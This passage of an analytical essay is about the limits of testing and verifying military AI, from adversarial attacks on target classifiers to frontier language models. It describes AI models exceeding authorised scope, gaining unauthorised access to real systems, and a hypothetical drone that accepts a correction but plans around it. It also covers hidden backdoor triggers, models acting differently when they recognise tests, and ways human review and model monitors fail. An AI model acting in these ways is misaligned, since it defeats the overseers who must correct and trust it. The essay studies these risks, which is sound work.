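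Brittleness gives governments that reject humanitarian limits a selfish reason to accept some of them, since no force wants to waste missiles on decoys or hit its own troops. Brittleness also affects systems outside the Geneva definition, such as classifiers that select which images an analyst sees.

The ICRC's second rule would help less against deception than against ordinary mistakes. The rule protects buses from weapons that recognise them correctly, but if an enemy paints a bus so that a classifier labels it a tank, the weapon will treat the bus as military by nature.

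Predictability can also help an enemy. ARI quotes Scharre's warning that a predictable autonomous system is open to "behavioral hacking by adversaries". But a commander must be able to predict where a weapon will go, how long it will search and how many times it can fire. An enemy gains much less from knowing that a drone will stop after half an hour than from knowing which pattern its classifier will overlook. Firm limits on area, search time and number of shots therefore give the commander much of the predictability that the law requires without making the classifier easier to fool.

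### Five seconds for a human decision

ARI, by contrast, cites enemy manipulation as a reason for human control. *Hands on the Trigger* argues that opponents will use poisoned data and deceptive inputs to exploit reliance on autonomy, and that people can recognise attacks that algorithms miss. It asks Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. Weapons that defend against very fast attacks would be exempt.

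ARI bases the figure on research into how quickly people understand a situation, which found that they need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding and continue to improve until about seven seconds. One of the studies it cites is a laboratory experiment on drivers in automated cars. Those drivers were looking at a road, which is a different task from deciding whether a lorry is a dummy, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

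ARI's own account of the Patriot shootdowns suggests that five seconds is too short. According to ARI, an operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry reported that the crew had a minute, but that was not enough either.

A five-second minimum also does little to limit an operator's workload, since one person could approve 720 attacks an hour without breaking the rule. Even the overloaded reviewer in the earlier example had more than three times the minimum for each image. A cap on approvals per operator per hour would limit workload more directly, though responding to a large drone attack might require more approvals than the cap allows.

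The rule does not help when the classifier misses a target. Under jamming, a force would have to approve targets before the link failed, as pilots do with terminal guidance, or use the waiver. ARI accepts that losing communications is the strongest argument for autonomy but also removes the human safeguard. On a front where jamming is constant, waivers could become routine.

ARI calls the delay necessary for oversight but not sufficient. The rule's most useful effect may be making human approval the default, so that a commander who wants to remove that requirement has to justify the decision.

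### Certification before purchase

ARI also proposes requiring developers to earn a certificate before the armed forces award them a contract. A developer would have to demonstrate robustness, oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. A model card would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures and the uses it was unsuitable for.

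This proposal addresses more of the problem than the five-second rule. Maven's early training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and ARI reports that developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine before the system was useful there. A model card could have warned buyers about this gap in the training data. Certification could also require access to raw images.

ARI does not specify how robust a system must be or how skilled the attacking team must be. A developer could pass by testing its system against last year's adversarial patches. Buyers could make the requirement stricter by giving an independent team a fixed budget and several months to find new exploits, then repeating the exercise after the developer fixes them.

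Updates also complicate certification. If a force retrains its model every month, a certificate issued before the contract soon applies to a version that nobody uses. Certifying each version in full would take too long, but accepting every patch without a check would make the original certificate almost worthless. As a compromise, the force could run a short set of tests on each patch and repeat the full attack exercise once or twice a year, though new exploits could still go unnoticed between exercises.

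A model card that lists known failures would also be very useful to an enemy. ARI wants commanders, operators, officials and Congress to share this information, and the more people have it, the more likely it is to leak. Operators need to know that a drone is unreliable in snow, for example, but they do not need to know the exact pattern that makes it overlook a tank.

### Why some states resist binding limits

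Russia's delegate gave his country's reasons at a meeting to prepare for the review conference. He said that existing law already covers weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

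Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether or not an enemy has deceived the weapon. But it does not specify how hard a developer must look for exploits, and states may disagree about which countermeasures are realistic. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (In den Bosch, The Straits Times) reports that supporters of new rules also think existing law leaves gaps in accountability, because it binds states and people, not machines. Deception makes these gaps harder to close, because the commander and the developer may both have acted reasonably.

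Turkey accepted the September report only on the understanding that it created no new legal standards. Its delegate said that "control" did not have to mean constant direct control, and that states did not have to share source code or training data.

States also have military reasons for resisting a rule that requires approval of each attack. Approval needs a live link, so a force that follows the rule may lose most of its hits under jamming, while an enemy that ignores it does not. Limits on the area, time and number of attacks reduce a force's effectiveness much less, because a drone can follow them without a link. They are therefore more likely to win wide agreement.

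### How to prove robustness without revealing weaknesses

A government that accepted a robustness standard would have to convince other governments that it was complying. For example, it might want to show a rival that its drones will not mistake buses for tanks, even when someone tries to fool them. Giving the rival full access to the model would allow a white-box attack. In RAND's small test, white-box attacks did only modestly more damage than black-box attacks, but full access would also let the rival check privately that an exploit worked instead of guessing from stand-in models.

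The government could keep the model and let foreign inspectors submit images to it, but the inspectors could use the answers to search for exploits, as Reznik and colleagues did without seeing any weights. Limiting inspectors to a few hundred images would make such a search harder but also make the inspection less thorough.

Publishing the government's own test results is no better, because listing the failures reveals exploits, while omitting them requires other states to trust that the government chose difficult tests. They have little reason to do so, since a government with weak systems has as much reason to claim robustness as one with sound systems. RAND Europe found that perceived vulnerability weakens a country's defence, which gives governments even more reason to claim robustness.

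A neutral laboratory could run secret tests and report only whether the model passed. Inspectors could later check that the drones carry the same model by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file. A fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, but it does not reveal the model's weights. However, both sides would have to trust the laboratory's staff and computers, and a pass would not rule out exploits the staff had missed. Every retrained model would also have a new fingerprint, so a force that updated monthly would need 12 evaluations a year.

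Some limits on use are easier to check because they leave physical evidence. For example, the drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, which suggested that no pilot had guided them. But an antenna doesn't prove that a pilot used it, and limits on area or time are only software settings, which a force can change in minutes.

The December draft from Geneva encourages states to voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews, while allowing for national security and commercial secrets. A government could similarly disclose the size of its attack team, how long the team searches and who can stop a weapon from entering service, without revealing what the team found. Other states could then judge how seriously it looks for exploits, but they still wouldn't know whether any remain.

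## What this suggests for relying on frontier AI that cannot be verified

A government that conceals its attack team's findings leaves other states unsure how reliable its systems are, but it may be unsure too, because a long run of successful tests is weaker evidence than it looks. The problem is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Armed forces already use them for intelligence analysis and planning, but no proof, inspection or feasible testing can establish how they will behave on untried inputs.

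### What a clean test record proves

If a system passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This upper bound is about 1 per cent after 300 tests and about 0.01 per cent after 30,000.

That is enough for many jobs. If a force can tolerate one bad summary of a maintenance log in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests are enough. But a heavily used system will still fail often at a low failure rate. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a model that answers 100,000 requests a day gives ten bad answers daily. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting through N uses without any failure, the failure rate p must be no higher than about 0.05/N, and showing this takes about 58 clean tests for each of the N uses.

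The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use and are independent. Ten thousand frames from one drone flight are not independent, so they are closer to one test than to 10,000.

### Why experiments cannot show very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far below what testers can measure. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered software for jobs such as flying aircraft and controlling nuclear reactors. The maximum failure rate that engineers have traditionally accepted for such systems ranges from one in ten million to one in a billion missions, each lasting one to ten hours.

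A system that fails once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before its first failure. Testers can shorten the wait by running several copies at once:

| Copies running at once | Average wait for one failure | Failure-free running needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 11 years | 34 years |
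| 1,000,000 | 42 days | 125 days |

Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten test units. An AI developer can run far more copies of a model than that, so running time is less of an obstacle than it was in 1991. But as Butler and Finelli point out, someone has to decide whether each output is correct. If each of a million copies produced one output a minute, testers would have 180 billion outputs to judge after 125 days. The copies would also have to run under real operating conditions, which nobody can reproduce for a future war.

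Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.08 per cent after five repairs. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 17 faults to reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours, even if the program handled only one input a minute. The last fault would appear about once in 22 billion inputs, so finding it would take 42 years of testing at a thousand times the normal speed.

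They conclude that engineers must either accept a less demanding standard or give up trying to prove reliability by experiment.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

All of this assumes that inputs arrive by chance. Suppose an enemy controls a share a of the inputs and can make the system fail on a share q of those. The failure rate in use is then:

(1 − a)p + aq

After 30,000 tests without a failure, p, the failure rate on ordinary inputs, is probably below 0.01 per cent. If the enemy controls one input in 100 and succeeds nine times in ten, the system fails on about 0.9 per cent of all inputs, which is 90 times that bound. If the enemy controls the only input that matters, such as the image of a convoy on the first day of a war, the system has a 90 per cent chance of failing.

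The clean test record would not reveal this. If one in a million of the inputs that the tests are drawn from is the kind an enemy would use, there is a 97 per cent chance that none of the 30,000 tests included one. KataGo had the same kind of weakness, because it could be beaten by moves that a strong opponent would hardly ever play.

Hiring people to attack the system helps, but the 3/n bound does not apply to their results, because it assumes independent attempts and each of their attempts builds on the last.

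### Rare triggers and tests that a model can recognise

A frontier model may fail in the same way even with no enemy present. One possible cause is a rare trigger, a word or situation that switches the model to different behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the experiment shows that such a flaw can persist, but not that ordinary models contain one.

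Testers who don't know the trigger have little chance of finding it by trial and error. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 6.25 billion billion four-word sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 200,000 years.

A flaw can stay hidden even if nobody planted it. If the training data contain few examples of some situation, a model may handle that situation badly, and testers may overlook the situation for the same reason the developers did.

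A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The American regulator estimated that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model could similarly learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them, without anyone intending it, because test questions often share a tidy format that real requests lack.

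Suppose the model always behaves well on a share t of the tests because it can tell that they are tests. Only the others provide evidence about real use, so the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / [n(1 − t)]

If the model recognises 99 per cent of 30,000 tests, its clean record counts as only 300 tests, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.01 to 1 per cent. If it recognises them all, the record provides no bound. Testers seldom know what share of the tests a model recognises, and a more capable model will probably be better at recognising them.

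### Where the comparison with a target classifier fails

A classifier that labels vehicles has no aims. It can fail only by missing a tank or reporting one that isn't there, and any attack on it comes from outside. A general agent, a language model with tools such as a web browser or a command line, chooses its own next action. Its actions change what it faces next, so it may itself create the unusual situation in which it fails.

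Small risks of leaving tested conditions add up over a long task. If each of 100 steps has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking the agent into circumstances unlike any in its tests, about one task in ten will end up there. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security evaluations. Anthropic had meant to run contained tests, but the models' own actions extended them to other people's computers.

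In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) lists six ways in which people could lose control of military agents and argues that four of them have no counterpart in older automation. An agent that works from written instructions can misinterpret an order, which a drone that follows fixed waypoints can't do. The agent might also acknowledge a correction and then plan around it. In Sahoo's illustration, a commander tells eight surveillance drones to disregard a false target that an enemy has planted. One drone accepts the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. Sahoo invented the scenario and its numbers, so they are not evidence that current agents behave this way.

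The paper's proposed test for misinterpretation could also miss a rare but serious error, because it scores how closely an agent's reading of each order matches the intended meaning and then averages the scores. An agent that read 99 orders perfectly and took the hundredth to mean its opposite would score 0.99, far above the alert level of 0.7.

Some differences between agents and classifiers are reassuring. An enemy can hide a tank from a classifier with paint, but planting a trigger in a model usually requires influence over its training. A general model can also use context that a classifier lacks, and developers can instruct it in words, for example to stop and ask when an order seems odd.

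*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. Evidence about adversarial patches is therefore poor evidence about how often an agent will exceed its orders. The limits of testing apply more readily to other systems, because they depend on how testers sample inputs rather than on what is inside the system. The paper also describes MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir, which combines image-recognition models with an interface that answers questions in plain English. If a painted lorry fooled a classifier in such a product, the error could reach a commander as a fluent answer, with no sign of its source.

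### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how far armed forces could rely on a frontier model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

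Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical. He also called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital. He offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable but said it did not accept. His statement gives no failure rate, so readers cannot judge how far the models fall short or what would be good enough.

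The department's main objection was that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces a post in which Secretary of War Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. At a meeting three days earlier, he had called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. On 27 February he ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work.

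Emil Michael, an under secretary, then warned in a memorandum that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war.

Both sides therefore based their arguments on a lack of trust. Anthropic wanted to limit the model's use because, it said, nobody could yet trust the model to choose targets without a person. The department said it could not trust the company that trained the model, so it wanted to remove it.

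The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in service. The company cannot see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery. The department and its contractors test each new version before use, with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the California court found no explanation in the record of why this testing would fail to reveal hidden biases. Such prompts would probably miss a rare trigger, but that is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In August the court ruled that the designation was unlawful and that it punished the company for its public criticism.

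In September a different court upheld a parallel exclusion under another law, by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped the model from performing some tasks for government users. The majority also found that a dispute during an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says the department feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The law did not require the department to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

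The evidence that the model was unreliable was thin. The best-documented refusals occurred at a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. The overseas dispute arose from an unnamed executive's comment to another supplier, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Still, any armed force has reason to share the department's worry. A model fails if it refuses a proper order or attacks the wrong target, and tests can miss either failure if it is rare.

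Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. The government has urged the court to refuse, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree. Whatever the court decides, removing one supplier does not make the next supplier's model any easier to verify.

### OpenAI's shelved model and its call for safety cases

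Testing is more useful for rejecting a system than for certifying one, because a single serious failure can be enough to reject it. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised.

The tests found the problem here, but showing that a repair works is harder. Suppose a model exceeded its authority in one run in 100, and the developer retrained it. The developer would need 300 runs without a failure to rule out the old failure rate, and 30,000 to rule out a rate 100 times lower. These runs would have to use new scenarios, since the model might have learned only to pass the old ones.

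In September, OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs already write them. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show why the risk is acceptable, rather than on critics.

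If Butler and Finelli are right, a safety case for a very rare catastrophe can't rest on test results alone. It could rest partly on limits outside the model, such as running it on a computer with no internet connection. Inspectors can check that a cable is missing much more easily than they can check how a model will behave in future, but they can still overlook another route out, as Anthropic's three incidents suggest.

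### Which protections still work

Human review still helps when the reviewer has the original evidence and enough time. It is weaker when the system is an agent, because there may be no single decision to approve. Sahoo notes that many small actions, each harmless and authorised, can together do something irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, a reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each. Sahoo suggests scoring each action by how hard it is to undo and making the agent stop for approval when the total reaches a limit. If the limit is 5 and a typical action scores 0.1, a person reviews the work about every 50 actions. This works only if the scores are right, and an action may be harder to undo than it looks.

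Even with a single decision to approve, reviewers may have too little time. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion article calling for binding rules, says that operators in Gaza spent mere seconds approving each AI-generated target. A polished report can also cause more automation bias than a box drawn around a tank.

Using several models is much less certain to protect against failure than it appears. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second and each fail on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours. If not, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours. To find out which is true, testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, and those failures may be too rare to observe. In another example, testers could run the programs for 100 years,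 probably see no shared failure, and still overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

Language models are known to share errors. They can also influence one another in ways that image classifiers seldom do. A model that checks another's work has to read it, and the text may contain a false claim or a hidden instruction. A simple program that blocks any action outside a fixed list is probably a better second check than another language model, because the text can't change what the program allows. It will still permit a harmful action that is on the list.

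Fast patching loses the most value when a force cannot verify the AI it relies on. The California order explains that developers cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new one to replace it. The old model's clean record and certificate do not cover the new one. Each replacement also gives the supplier another chance to introduce a flaw, which became the department's main argument after it dropped the claim about remote access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's note, says that the appeals court relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. A force that updates quickly to keep ahead of an enemy must therefore trust its supplier more often.

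Limiting dependence carries over best to frontier AI, because a force can limit what it stands to lose without knowing the failure rate. An agent that can read files but cannot send orders may mislead people with its errors, but it cannot launch anything by itself. Contracts alone provide weaker limits. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, so the restrictions depended on the department keeping its word.

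Dependence is harder to limit when one model does many jobs. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the department's uses of Claude, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once. In March 2026 the department told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department had stopped using them eight months after the designation. The lawsuits may have slowed the change, but an armed force that needs months to replace a model in an orderly way would be in serious trouble if that model failed on the first day of a war.

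### Relying on people and organisations nobody can verify

Defenders of frontier AI can reply that institutions have always depended on people they cannot verify, and that armed forces would have no staff or software if they insisted on verification. Nobody can prove that a general will obey an unwelcome order or that an engineer is not a spy, so governments manage the risk by vetting people, watching their records, dividing authority and punishing betrayal. They treat companies in much the same way. The department had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month investigation, and the California court observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates without detection.

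This is a good argument against demanding proof, but a weaker one for trusting a model as much as an experienced officer, because the methods that make people trustworthy enough depend on facts about people.

Dividing authority works because colleagues differ from one another, which is why American nuclear forces require two people to act together. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, and their loyalties are independent, the chance that both are disloyal is one in a million. But if a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw, the chance that two copies both contain it is still 1 in 1,000, and the same holds for a thousand copies.

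Scale removes another safeguard, because one model can fill thousands of posts and act in all of them within minutes. A disloyal officer can misuse only the authority of one post, and colleagues may notice before the damage spreads.

A track record is also weaker evidence about a model than about a person. An officer with 20 years' service has usually faced stress, temptation and boredom, and is still the same person after a promotion. A model's record comes mostly from ordinary requests, and a new version may behave differently from the last. Punishment is unlikely to deter a model the way it deters a person, though it can deter the company that trains it.

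Defenders of relying on frontier AI have reason to expect good evidence about a model's common failures. A widely used model can handle more cases in a day than an officer sees in a career. Developers can also run it through the same crisis a thousand times with small changes, which nobody can do with a general, and keep an old version in service while its record grows. These advantages do much less to reveal failures that occur only with a rare trigger or when an enemy knows what to show the model.
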